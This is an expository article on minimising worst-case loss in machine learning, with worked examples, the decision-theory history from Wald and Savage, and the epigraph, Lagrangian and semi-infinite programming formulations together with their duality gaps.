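# Worst-Case Loss over a Data Domain as a Robustness Objective, and Its Epigraph and Lagrangian Forms

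## Average loss, worst-case loss and the reasons to choose the worst case

The worst-case loss of a machine-learning model is the largest error it makes on any input in a stated domain. Engineers usually train models to minimise the average error over a set of examples, but a model with a small average error can still do very badly on a few inputs. Minimising the worst-case loss is a robustness objective because it aims to keep the error tolerable across the whole domain. This objective has two main forms. The epigraph form minimises a single number t, subject to the error at every point being at most t. The Lagrangian form attaches a weight to every point, which turns the task into a search for the distribution of data on which the model does worst.

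### Models, losses and domains

A model here is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. It takes an input x, such as an image, and returns a prediction. The loss ℓ(θ; x, y) is a non-negative number that measures how far the prediction is from the correct answer y. Under squared loss, for example, a prediction of 3 has a loss of 4 if the correct answer is 5. The data distribution P gives the probability of each data point (x, y). The domain is the set of data points on which we want a guarantee, often every point that P can produce.

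One loss per data point is not yet something to minimise, because a change in θ lowers some losses and raises others. Hu, Wang and Lyu (2022), in *Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning*, separate the individual loss, on one sample, from the aggregate loss, which combines the individual losses into a single number. Practitioners tend to choose the first with some care and then take the average for the second more or less by default. The average loss is the expected loss under P:

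A(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; x, y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

Nobody knows P exactly, so training minimises the mean loss over a finite sample (the textbook name is empirical risk minimisation). The worst-case loss uses a different aggregate:

W(θ) = sup ℓ(θ; x, y), over all (x, y) in the domain.

The abbreviation "sup" stands for supremum, the least upper bound. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) it appears as the smallest t such that every loss is at most t. On a finite list that is just the largest entry. An infinite set need not have a largest entry: the losses 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on never reach 1, yet 1 is their supremum. (A variant, the essential supremum, disregards sets of points that have probability zero.)

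W is a much stricter objective than the average loss, most clearly when the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (2016) notes that a worst-case loss below 1 on the training set then means the model gets every example right, while an average loss below 1 means only that it gets at least one right.

### Four numbers

Take about the smallest model there is, a single number θ with no input at all, and ask it to stand in for four targets, 0, 0, 0 and 10, under squared loss. Then

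A(θ) = [3θ² + (10 − θ)²] / 4 and W(θ) = max{θ², (10 − θ)²}.

Setting the derivative of A to zero gives 8θ = 20, so A is smallest at θ = 2.5, the mean of the targets. The loss there is 6.25 at each zero and 56.25 at the 10, for an average of 18.75. Raising θ from 2.5 lowers the loss at the 10 and increases the loss at the zeros, so W is smallest where the two losses are equal. This happens at θ = 5, where the loss at every target is 25 and the average is therefore also 25. Minimizing W instead of A cuts the worst loss by more than half but makes the loss at each zero four times as large.

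The gap widens as the odd point gets rarer. With 999 zeros and one 10, the mean is 0.01, the average loss is about 0.1 and the loss at the 10 is 99.8. In general, if the loss is non-negative and its average is A, the loss at a point of probability p can be at most A/p, which is a weak bound when p is small. The worst-case solution stays at 5, and its average loss of 25 is now about 250 times the lowest possible, so preferring it requires a good reason to care about that one point.

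There is a continuum between the two solutions. In *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020) multiply each loss by a number they call the tilt, average the exponentials of the results, take the logarithm and divide by the tilt. As the tilt goes to zero this becomes the average loss, and as it goes to infinity, the maximum loss. They proved, for a class of models that includes linear and logistic regression, that as the tilt rises from zero the largest loss at the solution never increases and the average loss never decreases. On the four targets, a tilt of 0.1 puts θ at about 4.54, with an average loss of 22.9 and a worst loss of 29.8.

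A simulation in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) shows the same tradeoff with 1,000 training points, an expected tenth of them from a minority group. The model trained on average loss had the lowest average loss and the highest minority loss, while the model trained for the worst case did well on the minority group but had a higher average loss. The methods in between gave up less average performance for a smaller improvement on the minority group.

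### Three objectives that go by the same name

People also use "worst case" for two quantities other than W, and a result about one of the three does not apply to the others without further argument.

One of the two exists because W is so hard to compute. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, point out that the cost of an exhaustive search can grow exponentially with the dimension of the input, and that a search would need the correct answer at every input, which is exactly what the model has to learn. They settle for a local stand-in. Around each data point they take a neighbourhood, the points of the domain within a distance ε of x, find the largest loss inside it while holding y fixed, and average these local maxima over the data:

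R(θ) = E[sup ℓ(θ; x′, y)], with x′ ranging over the neighbourhood of x.

This is the adversarial risk. If ε is small enough, the correct answer does not change inside the neighbourhood, so it needs to be known only at the original data points.

The other quantity reverses the order of the operations. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, treat the population as a mixture of groups, take the average loss inside each group, and then take the largest of these averages:

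G(θ) = max over groups g of E[ℓ(θ; x, y)], with (x, y) drawn from group g.

The worst-group loss G is the largest of the groups' average losses. The average loss on any mixture of the groups is at most G, so an upper bound on G also bounds the average loss, whatever the groups' proportions. Minimising G is a case of distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the largest expected loss over a set of candidate distributions, in this case all mixtures of the groups.

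The quantities satisfy A ≤ G ≤ W and A ≤ R ≤ W. A is a weighted mean of the group averages, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, G, and no group average can exceed the largest single loss, W. Every point lies in its own neighbourhood, so R is at least A. R is at most W as long as the shifted points, with their old answers, remain inside the domain. If ε is so large that the correct answer at x′ differs from the one at x, correct predictions count as errors in R, and R can exceed W.

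Either G or R can be the larger, as the four targets show. The groups are {0, 0} and {0, 10}. For R, an adversary may swap each target for any of the others within distance ε.

| Quantity | θ = 2.5 | θ = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average loss A | 18.75 | 25 |
| Adversarial risk R, ε below 10 | 18.75 | 25 |
| Worst-group loss G | 31.25 | 25 |
| Adversarial risk R, ε = 10 | 56.25 | 25 |
| Worst-case loss W | 56.25 | 25 |

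With ε below 10 the adversary can change nothing, and R equals A. At ε = 10 every target can become the 10, and R equals W. G depends as heavily on the choice of groups. Putting the three zeros in one group and the 10 in another raises it from 31.25 to 56.25 at θ = 2.5. A small W guarantees a small G and a small R, but the converse does not hold. A low R covers only the surroundings of typical data points, and a low G still allows a very high loss at one member of a group whose average loss is low.

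### A minority or a mistake

Suppose the four targets are the needs of four users, and the user with target 10 is the only member of a minority. The average-loss solution then gives that user nine times the loss of each other user, only because the other three outnumber them. θ = 5 gives all four the same loss, so someone who thinks the service owes each user the same will choose it.

Now suppose the 10 is a typing error for 0, so the right θ is 0. The error puts the mean off by 2.5 and the worst-case solution off by 5. The worst-case solution depends as much on the one wrong point as on all the correct points together.

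We can't tell from the numbers 0, 0, 0, 10 alone which story is true. The same problem arises in real data sets. *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues, 2022) explains that minority examples and corrupted examples both have high loss, but minority examples need more weight while corrupted ones need to be removed. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) left open whether any algorithm could be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers. Researchers are still working on this, for example in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026). Much of the disagreement over worst-case training depends on whether people picture a high-loss point as a minority example or a corrupted one.

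### Why choose the worst case

An average can hide rare failures. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A radiologist who reviewed the model's errors noticed that the missed cases often had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert as treatment. The score was 0.94 on patients with a drain and 0.77 on patients without one. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated, although untreated cases are the ones that can be fatal. *There is no free benchmark* makes a similar point about legal AI, where a decision to rely on a system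 can depend on its worst outcomes as much as on its average.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, calculates that over more than 270 million miles its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that California nevertheless barred them from freeways on November 11, 2026, after three cars had entered an active construction closure and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt, so these incidents would add nothing to an injury count however it was aggregated, and averaging is only part of the issue. Still, the regulator judged the cars by what they do in a rare situation. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) similarly treats a low mean error with a heavy upper tail as unsafe in driving and medical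 decisions.

Testing on random inputs does not reliably find rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. A deliberate search for the worst input can find failures that random sampling misses.

Some inputs are not random. A spammer rewrites an email until it gets through the filter, so the email's probability under the data distribution doesn't matter. This is the security reason for using the worst case. Research usually formalizes it as adversarial risk, in which an attacker may alter each input only slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) object that most papers on defences study abstract games that match no specific security concern.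 A spammer, for example, need not keep the changes small. Carlini and colleagues largely concede this, but argue that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. Testing against small changes is therefore much more useful for exposing weak models than for certifying strong ones.

Another reason to choose the worst case is that a model with a low average loss can still make far more errors on some groups than on others. Sagawa and colleagues trained an image classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds on 4,795 pictures, only 56 of which showed a waterbird against a land background. Average-loss training gave 97.3% accuracy on test images overall and 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Language models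 show similar gaps. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. In *DEPART* (2026), the average score for the languages with the most web resources is nearly twice that for the languages with the fewest, and languages rank in much the same order across models.

Hashimoto and colleagues add that the disparity can grow with repeated training. If poor accuracy drives users away, a badly served minority shrinks, counts for less in the next round of training, and gets still worse service, so a model that started out fair can become unfair. They describe their remedy, which limits the loss of every group above a certain size, as in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the worst-off fare. Judging by the worst-off is one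 of several ideas of fairness. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* that a low worst-group loss does not imply, for example, that predictions are independent of sex or race.

Finally, some requirements make sense only if they hold at every point. A credit model should not change its decision when the applicant's recorded gender changes, and it makes little sense to require this only on average. Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026), in *Everywhere Learning*, show that average limits become less adequate as the number of requirements grows. Suppose two losses must each stay at or below 1. On half of the data the first loss is 0 and the second is 2, and on the other half the values are swapped. Both losses average 1, so both requirements hold on average, but no data point meets both. Boero and colleagues therefore impose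 each limit separately at almost every data point.

Each limit of this kind has a Lagrange multiplier, which the four targets can illustrate. Suppose someone wants the smallest average loss with no single loss above 36. At θ = 2.5 the loss at the 10 is too high, so θ has to rise until (10 − θ)² = 36. That happens at θ = 4, where the average loss is 21. The multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable average would fall if the limit were loosened slightly. At the 10 it is 0.25, so raising the limit there from 36 to 37 lowers the best average by about 0.25. The loss at each zero is 16, well inside the limit, so loosening the limit there changes nothing and those multipliers are zero.

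The Lagrange multiplier also acts as a weight. If we drop the limit and minimise the average loss plus 0.25 times the loss at the 10, the answer is again θ = 4, because the 10 now has weight 0.5 and each zero has weight 0.25. Boero and colleagues give every data point its own multiplier and divide it by the point's probability, so the 10 has a multiplier of 0.25/0.25 = 1 in this example. A large multiplier then marks a point that strongly affects the optimum but rarely appears in a sample.

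## The worst case as a linear program in one threshold (1940s to 1960s)

The general theory of worst-case decisions comes from the statistics of the 1940s. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, studied an experimenter who must act on data knowing only that their distribution F belongs to some class Ω. A decision function δ specifies what to observe and what to decide afterwards. Its risk r(F, δ) is the expected loss from wrong decisions plus the expected cost of the observations when F is the true distribution. A minimax decision function minimises the supremum of r(F, δ) over F in Ω. This is the same problem as minimising W(θ), with δ in place of the parameters and F in place of the data point.

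Wald thought the rule reasonable when the experimenter has no prior distribution, that is, no probabilities for the candidates in Ω. He treated the problem as a game of the kind John von Neumann had analysed, in which Nature chooses F, the experimenter chooses δ, and the experimenter incurs the risk r(F, δ). He admitted that we can hardly suppose Nature wants the risk to be high. But because the experimenter does not know Nature's choice, Wald thought it perhaps not unreasonable to behave as if it did.

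He also used the game to prove a theorem about priors over Ω. Each prior has a smallest achievable average risk, and the least favourable prior is the one for which this value is largest. Under weak conditions, a minimax solution also minimises the average risk under the least favourable prior.

### Savage's ladder

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, argued that Wald's rule is untenable when applied to raw costs. Someone is about to use a ladder and wonders whether it is defective. The costs, in arbitrary units, are as follows (a negative cost is a gain).

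| Cost | Ladder defective | Ladder sound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buy a new ladder | 1 | 1 |
| Use the old ladder | 10 | −1 |

The worst-case loss is 1 for buying a new ladder and 10 for using the old one, so the minimax rule is to buy. Suppose a free test is right nine times in ten. Someone who follows the test and has a defective ladder loses 1 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1, for an expected loss of 1.9. That is more than 1, so the rule is still to buy, whatever the test shows. Savage thought it absurd that no amount of evidence for the old ladder could change the decision.

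His remedy was to subtract from each cost the lowest cost achievable in the same circumstances. Most people now call the difference regret, a word Savage avoided because he found it too emotional. If the ladder is defective, buying has regret 0 and using it has regret 9; if it is sound, buying has regret 2 and using it has regret 0. Without the test, the smallest worst-case regret is about 1.64, achieved by buying with probability 9/11 and using the ladder otherwise. Following the test reduces the worst-case regret to 0.9, so the test is now worth using.

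Wald always stated the rule in terms of raw costs, though Savage reports that in conversation Wald was tentatively sympathetic to using regret instead. In the problems Wald regarded as typical, each state of the world has some act with zero cost, so cost and regret are the same.

The distinction between loss and regret matters when part of the loss is unavoidable. Savage takes an example from the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann. Someone has seen n tosses of a coin that lands heads with unknown probability p, and must announce a number q between 0 and 1. The fine is (1 − q)² if the next toss is heads and q² if it is tails, which averages (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term is due to chance and is largest, at 1/4, when p = 1/2. Always announcing q = 1/2 gives an expected fine of 1/4 for every p, and any other rule has a higher expected fine at p = 1/2. So the minimax rule for the fine ignores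 the tosses. The regret is (q − p)², and the minimax rule for regret does use the tosses. A model that minimises the worst loss over groups can have the same problem if one group's answers are much noisier than the others'.

Replacing loss with regret does not remove all pessimism. In the example with targets 0, 0, 0 and 10, each target has some θ with zero loss, so regret equals loss, and the solution stays at θ = 5 even with 999 zeros. Savage found the same insensitivity to numbers when he took the supremum over the members of a group with different opinions. He called the resulting rule "flagrantly undemocratic" because the number of members who hold an opinion does not affect the result.

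The statistician Herman Chernoff found that when we minimize the worst regret, adding an option that we don't choose can reverse our choice between two others. Suppose the costs in two possible states of the world are 6 and 0 for act A, and 3 and 4 for act B. With only these two acts available, the worst regret is 3 for A and 4 for B, so we choose A. If we add an act C with costs 0 and 10, the lowest cost in the first state drops to 0. The worst regrets for A, B and C are then 6, 4 and 10, so we choose B. Savage compared this to a customer who hears that the butcher has geese and therefore buys a duck instead of a chicken. Minimizing the worst raw cost avoids this problem because an act's worst cost doesn't depend on which other acts are available.

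Savage replied that nobody claimed the rule finds the best act. He saw it as a rule of thumb, useful when the worst regret is small compared with the possible losses from the alternatives. But he accepted one of the objections. The natural estimate of a coin's probability of heads, p, from 100,000 tosses is the share of heads, while the minimax estimate under squared error lies slightly closer to 1/2. The natural estimate's expected squared error is only 0.64% larger at p = 1/2, and it is smaller once p is 0.04 or more away from 1/2. Few people would give up accuracy over most of the range for an improvement that small. In the 1971 preface to the second edition, Savage listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

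These objections concern when to use a worst-case objective. The method for computing one came from curve fitting and linear programming.

### Fitting a curve by its largest error

In the 1850s the mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev studied which polynomial of a given degree stays closest to a function over a whole interval, where closeness means the largest gap between the two. A small case is to approximate x² by a straight line a + bx for x between 0 and 1:

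minimise over a and b the maximum of |x² − a − bx|, for x in [0, 1].

The maximum is awkward to handle with calculus because it has kinks wherever the worst x changes. Linear programming, the minimisation of a linear function under linear inequalities, offers a way round this. Its main algorithm, the simplex method, dates from 1947. We add one unknown, the threshold t, and require that no error exceed it. The condition |x² − a − bx| ≤ t is the same as two linear conditions,

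x² − a − bx ≤ t and −x² + a + bx ≤ t.

On the eleven points 0, 0.1, …, 1, this gives 22 linear inequalities in the three unknowns a, b and t, and the objective is t. The solution is the line x − 1/8 with t = 1/8. The same line is best over the whole interval.

### The epigraph form

Nothing in this step depends on lines or on absolute errors. Write z for a data point (x, y) and Z for the domain, and hold θ fixed for now. Since the supremum is the least upper bound on the losses,

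W(θ) = inf { t : ℓ(θ; z) ≤ t for every z in Z }.

If the loss has no upper bound, no t qualifies, and the infimum of an empty set is by convention +∞, which is the right value. To minimise W we let θ vary as well:

minimise t over θ and t, subject to ℓ(θ; z) ≤ t for every z in Z.

This program has the same optimal value as minimising W. If a pair (θ, t) satisfies the constraints, then t is an upper bound on the losses at θ, so t ≥ W(θ), and the program's optimal value is at least the smallest value of W. For any θ with a finite W(θ), the pair (θ, W(θ)) satisfies the constraints, so the optimal value is also at most the smallest value of W. The pairs that satisfy the constraints are the points on or above the graph of W, a region called the epigraph, which gives the form its name.

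For a fixed θ, the program is linear in its single variable t, whatever the model is. Even a neural network with a billion parameters has, once their values are fixed, just one number as its loss at each data point. The program finds the smallest t that is at least as large as every loss, and all the difficulty is in the number of constraints, one for each data point.

The program is linear in θ and t jointly only if we can write each constraint as linear inequalities in them. We can do this for the absolute error of a linear model, as in the line fit. The squared error gives a constraint with a curved boundary, so the joint problem is convex but not linear. A change of variable sometimes makes it linear. For the four targets, θ² ≤ t and (10 − θ)² ≤ t are the same as |θ| ≤ √t and |10 − θ| ≤ √t, so minimising √t is a linear program in θ and √t, with the solution θ = 5, √t = 5. The loss of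 a neural network is not convex in θ, so the joint problem is not guaranteed to be easy to solve.

*Robust Optimization* (Diehl, 2026), a set of course slides, uses the same extra variable to move uncertainty from an objective into the constraints. *Specifying and Solving Robust Empirical Risk Minimization Problems Using CVXPY* (Luxenberg, Malik and colleagues, 2024) lets each input lie anywhere in its own uncertainty set and minimises the sum of the worst cases, with one such variable for each data point. For losses that grow with the absolute error of a linear model, it also splits each absolute value into two inequalities. If an input can be anywhere within distance ρ of its recorded value, the largest absolute error is the absolute error at the recorded value plus ρ times the length of the parameter vector.

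Luxenberg and colleagues tested the method on Airbnb rental prices in London, where they hid each property's exact location and kept only the one-kilometre square that contained it. The robust fits had a lower test error than a fit without any location data. But replacing each unknown location with the centre of its uncertainty set did nearly as well and was much simpler, so they don't recommend the robust method for this problem.

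### From constraints to weights

The Lagrangian turns the list of constraints into a list of prices. Take a finite domain z₁, …, zₙ, keep θ fixed, and write ℓᵢ for the loss at zᵢ. For each constraint ℓᵢ ≤ t, choose a multiplier ψᵢ ≥ 0 and add ψᵢ times the excess of ℓᵢ over t to the objective:

L(t, ψ) = t + Σ ψᵢ(ℓᵢ − t) = t(1 − Σψᵢ) + Σ ψᵢℓᵢ.

If t is below some ℓᵢ, an adversary who chooses the multipliers to maximise L can make it arbitrarily large by raising ψᵢ. If t is at or above every loss, the adversary's best choice is to set ψᵢ to zero wherever ℓᵢ < t, which gives L = t. Choosing t to minimise the adversary's maximum is therefore the original problem.

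The dual problem reverses the order. The adversary commits to ψ, and then we choose t to minimise L. Since t appears only in the term t(1 − Σψᵢ), there are three cases. If the multipliers sum to less than one, we can push L to −∞ by letting t go to −∞. If they sum to more than one, we can do the same by letting t go to +∞. Only if they sum to exactly one does t drop out, and then L equals Σψᵢℓᵢ. An adversary who wants L to be large must therefore choose non-negative weights that sum to one. These are a probability distribution over the data points, and the dual problem is

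maximise Σ ψᵢℓᵢ over all probability distributions ψ.

A weighted average can never exceed the largest of its terms, and it equals the largest term if all the weight is there. Hence

max ℓᵢ = max over ψ of Σ ψᵢℓᵢ.

The worst-case loss is the largest expected loss under any distribution on the domain, and a distribution ψ that attains it is a worst-case distribution.

When the limits are fixed in advance, the multipliers need not add up to any particular number. With a limit of 36 on every loss, for example, the four targets gave multipliers of 0.25 and zero. Here we minimise the limit t itself, and the multipliers must add up to 1. Each multiplier is the rate at which the best t responds to one loss, and raising all the losses by 1 raises the best t by exactly 1.

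At an optimum, t = Σψᵢℓᵢ. Because the weights sum to one, this is the same as Σψᵢ(t − ℓᵢ) = 0. No term is negative, so every term is zero, which means each point has either ψᵢ = 0 or ℓᵢ = t. By this condition, called complementary slackness, only points at the maximum carry weight. If several points tie for the maximum, any division of the weight among them is optimal at this fixed θ.

### Weights when the parameters vary

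When θ varies too, the division of the weight matters. The adversary now chooses ψ first, we answer with the θ that minimises the weighted average loss, and the dual function is the value that results:

g(ψ) = min over θ of Σ ψᵢ ℓ(θ; zᵢ).

For any ψ, g(ψ) is at most the worst-case loss of every θ, because a weighted average cannot exceed the maximum. So if g(ψ) equals the worst-case loss of some θ, that θ is optimal, and ψ is a certificate of its optimality.

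For the targets 0, 0, 0 and 10, the direct method is to find the smallest t for which some θ satisfies θ² ≤ t and (10 − θ)² ≤ t. These conditions require θ ≤ √t and θ ≥ 10 − √t, which are compatible only if 10 − √t ≤ √t. So t is at least 25, and at t = 25 the only choice is θ = 5.

For the dual way, let w be the total weight on the target 0 and 1 − w the weight on 10. The weighted average loss is wθ² + (1 − w)(10 − θ)². Its derivative is zero at θ = 10(1 − w), and putting this back gives

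g(w) = 100w(1 − w)² + 100(1 − w)w² = 100w(1 − w).

| Weight w on target 0 | Best θ | Lower bound g(w) | Worst-case loss at that θ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 18.75 | 56.25 |

The maximum is 25 at w = 1/2, the same value as before. The row with w = 0.75 corresponds to ordinary average-loss training, because three of the four targets are 0. It shows that no θ can have a worst-case loss below 18.75. At θ = 5 all four points have the same loss, so complementary slackness allows any w, but θ = 5 minimizes the weighted loss only when w = 1/2. The three zero targets can split their total weight of 1/2 in any way, and the same would be true of 999 zero targets.

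The formula 100w(1 − w) is also the variance of a variable that equals 0 with probability w and 10 otherwise. When the model is a single constant and the loss is squared error, the lowest achievable weighted loss is the weighted variance of the targets. The worst-case distribution therefore maximizes this variance by putting half of the weight on the smallest target and half on the largest.

Savage proved one of his examples this way. Three coins are either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny, in an unknown order, giving six cases. A player must guess the denomination of the odd coin, pays 8 for a wrong guess, and may inspect one coin for a fee of 1. Inspecting a random coin and guessing the opposite denomination is wrong one time in three, so the expected cost is 1 + 8/3 = 3⅔ in every case. To show that no method has a lower worst case, Savage gave the six cases equal weight.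 Guessing without inspection then costs 4 on average, inspecting a coin and ignoring it costs 5, guessing the same denomination costs 6⅓, and guessing the opposite costs 3⅔. A method's worst case is at least its average, and no method averages less than 3⅔, so none has a worst case below 3⅔.

The two numbers can differ if the choice of θ is restricted. Suppose only θ = 0 and θ = 10 are available for the four targets. Each has a worst-case loss of 100, but the best lower bound from the weights is 50, at w = 1/2. Tossing a coin between the two values closes the gap by lowering the worst expected loss to 50. Wald and Savage both allowed such randomised choices, and von Neumann had shown that they always make the two numbers equal when each side has finitely many options. Randomising is unnecessary if the loss is convex in θ and the set of parameters is convex, because the average of the parameters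 is at least as good as a random choice among them.

### Infinitely many constraints

Most domains of interest are infinite. The line that approximates x² has only two parameters and a threshold, but it must satisfy a constraint at every x in [0, 1]. An optimisation problem with finitely many variables and infinitely many constraints is called a semi-infinite program. Charnes, Cooper and Kortanek began a duality theory for such problems in *A duality theory for convex programs with convex constraints* (1962). They extended it in *Duality in Semi-Infinite Programs and Some Works of Haar and Carathéodory* (1963), which builds on a little-known paper by Alfréd Haar on linear inequalities.

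With infinitely many points, the list of weights becomes a measure, a rule that assigns a non-negative mass to each region of the domain, and the sum becomes an integral. If the total mass is one, the measure is a probability distribution. For a fixed θ the earlier argument goes through almost unchanged:

W(θ) = max over probability measures ψ on Z of ∫ ℓ(θ; z) dψ(z),

as long as the loss is continuous in z and the domain is compact, which for sets of ordinary vectors means closed and bounded. A continuous function on a compact set reaches its maximum at some point z*. No average exceeds the loss at z*, and the measure with all its mass at z* attains it. So the primal and the dual have the same value and there is no duality gap. A single point with all the mass has no density, so more care is necessary if we allow only distributions with densities, as Moro and Chamon (2024), in *Solving Differential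 Equations with Constrained Learning*, do.

The joint problem also needs only finitely many points if it is convex. In the line fit, the error x² − (x − 1/8) is 1/8 at x = 0, −1/8 at x = 1/2 and 1/8 at x = 1, and it is smaller in size everywhere else. Give these three points the weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. For any line a + bx with error e(x), the weighted average of the absolute errors is at least

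(1/4)e(0) − (1/2)e(1/2) + (1/4)e(1).

The terms in a and b cancel, leaving −(1/2)(1/4) + (1/4)(1) = 1/8. So no line can keep its error below 1/8 at all three points, and therefore none can on the whole interval.

For the general case, suppose θ has p components, the loss is convex and differentiable in θ, the loss and its gradient are continuous, and the domain is compact. Let θ* be a minimiser of W. A data point is active if its loss at θ* equals the maximum t*. The argument uses the gradients of the loss with respect to θ at the active points.

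If one direction lowered the loss at every active point, a small enough step that way would lower all the active losses and, by compactness, keep the others below t*. W would then fall, contradicting the choice of θ*, so no such direction exists. By a standard theorem on separating convex sets, some weighted average of the active gradients therefore equals zero, and by a theorem of Constantin Carathéodory, p + 1 of the gradients are enough to form it.

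With these weights as ψ, the weighted average loss is convex and has zero gradient at θ*, so θ* minimises it. Its value there is t* because every point with positive weight is active. The lower bound g(ψ) therefore equals the worst-case loss at θ*, and at most p + 1 points have positive weight. The line has two parameters and needs three points. In the example with four targets, there is one parameter and two points are needed, 0 and 10. Their gradients at θ = 5 are 10 and −10, so their weights are equal.

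### Adding the most violated point

If a few points determine the solution, we can search for them. Exchange methods do this, and they go back to an algorithm for polynomial fitting that Evgeny Remez published in 1934. Cutting-plane methods, which became common in convex optimisation around 1960, use the same idea.

1. Solve the program with constraints at only a few points. This gives parameters θₖ and a threshold tₖ.
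2. Search the whole domain for the point where the loss at θₖ is largest.
3. If that loss is at most tₖ, stop. Otherwise add the point to the list and go back to step 1.

Each round gives a lower and an upper bound on the true optimum. The lower bound is tₖ, because leaving out constraints cannot raise the minimum, and the upper bound is the worst-case loss of θₖ. Diehl likewise notes that a program with constraints only at sampled points is always too optimistic.

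We start the line fit with the points 0, 0.4 and 1. The best line is x − 0.12, with a threshold of 0.12. Its largest error over the whole interval is 0.13, at x = 0.5, so the optimal threshold lies between 0.12 and 0.13. After we add 0.5, the solution is x − 0.125, with a threshold of 0.125. No x in the interval has a larger error, so the method stops. The error at 0.4 is now only 0.115, so by complementary slackness that point has zero weight and we can drop it. Exchange methods drop such points, while the simplest cutting-plane methods keep every constraint.

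If the constraints are curved in θ, a cutting-plane method replaces each with a tangent line, which never lies above a convex loss. For the four targets, with θ limited to between 0 and 10, the method can start at θ = 2.5. The worst target there is 10, and the tangent to its loss gives the linear constraint t ≥ 93.75 − 15θ. Under this constraint alone, the minimum is at θ = 10, where the worst target is 0 and the tangent gives t ≥ 20θ − 100. The two lines cross at θ ≈ 5.54, where their height, 10.7, is a lower bound on the optimum and the actual worst-case loss, 30.6, is an upper bound. One more tangent moves θ to about 4.77 and narrows the bounds to 22.2 and 27.3, around the true optimum of 25.

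Step 2 takes the most computation, because finding the most violated point means maximising the loss over the whole domain, which is the same as computing W(θₖ). For the line fit, this takes only school calculus. Diehl describes another easy case, in which the domain is a polytope (a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners) and the loss is convex in z. The maximum is then at a corner, so we need to check only the corners. The absolute error of a linear model is convex in z, but a box with 30 features has more than a billion corners. If the loss is not convex in z, the worst point may be in the interior, and checking the corners can miss it.

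Another approach is to work on the weights directly. *On Haar's dual problem* (1996) studies the dual problem in which only finitely many points carry weight, how it reduces to an ordinary linear program, and how finite subprograms approximate it.

### A linear program with a gap

Haar's statement about linear inequalities seemed to imply that a semi-infinite linear program and its dual always have the same value. Duffin and Karlovitz (1965), in *An Infinite Linear Program with a Duality Gap*, showed that the statement needs a qualification. They constructed a program that has a finite minimum although no weights satisfy the constraints of its dual. In a variation, the program and its dual have different finite values.

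A program with two unknowns, u and v, shows both effects:

minimise v, subject to us² + vs ≥ 0 for every s in [0, 1].

For s > 0, dividing by s gives the constraint us + v ≥ 0. As s approaches zero, the term us vanishes for any u, so v cannot be negative. The minimum is 0, at u = v = 0.

Now attach weights ψ(s) ≥ 0 to the constraints. The Lagrangian is

v(1 − Σψ(s)s) − uΣψ(s)s².

The minimum over u is −∞ unless Σψ(s)s² is zero, which requires all the weight to be at s = 0. But then Σψ(s)s is also zero, the coefficient of v is 1, and the minimum over v is −∞. No choice of weights gives a finite lower bound. If we add the constraint v ≥ −1, the minimum stays at 0, and the dual now has a solution, which puts a weight of one on the new constraint and gives the bound −1, leaving a gap of 1. Replacing the weights with a measure gives the same result, since a measure for which the integral of s²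 is zero also has all its mass at s = 0.

The gap arises because it takes infinitely many constraints to force v ≥ 0. If the smallest positive s in a finite selection is 0.01, for example, then u = 100 allows v = −1. With a smaller s, a larger u does the same. An exchange method would therefore return −1 in every round, although the answer is 0. Karney (1980), in *Duality and Approximation in Semi-Infinite Programs*, reviews gaps of this kind and considers the value of a program under only its first n constraints. If we use only s = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on in the example, that value is −1 for every n, while the value of the full program is 0.

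More general weights cannot close the gap in one natural setting. Basu, Martin and Ryan (2013), in *On the sufficiency of finite support duals in semi-infinite linear programming*, proved that when there are countably many constraints and the constraint space is all sequences of real numbers, allowing every linear price system gives the same dual value as weights on finitely many constraints. But Basu, Martin and Ryan (2015), in *Strong duality and sensitivity analysis in semi-infinite linear programming*, obtained duality in other constraint spaces with prices that no finite list of weights can represent.

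In the example, the constraints can be written as u/n + v ≥ 0, and their left-hand sides converge to v as n grows. A multiplier on this limit, rather than on any single constraint, enforces v ≥ 0 directly and closes the gap. Not every sequence has a limit, however, so such a multiplier is defined only on a smaller space of sequences.

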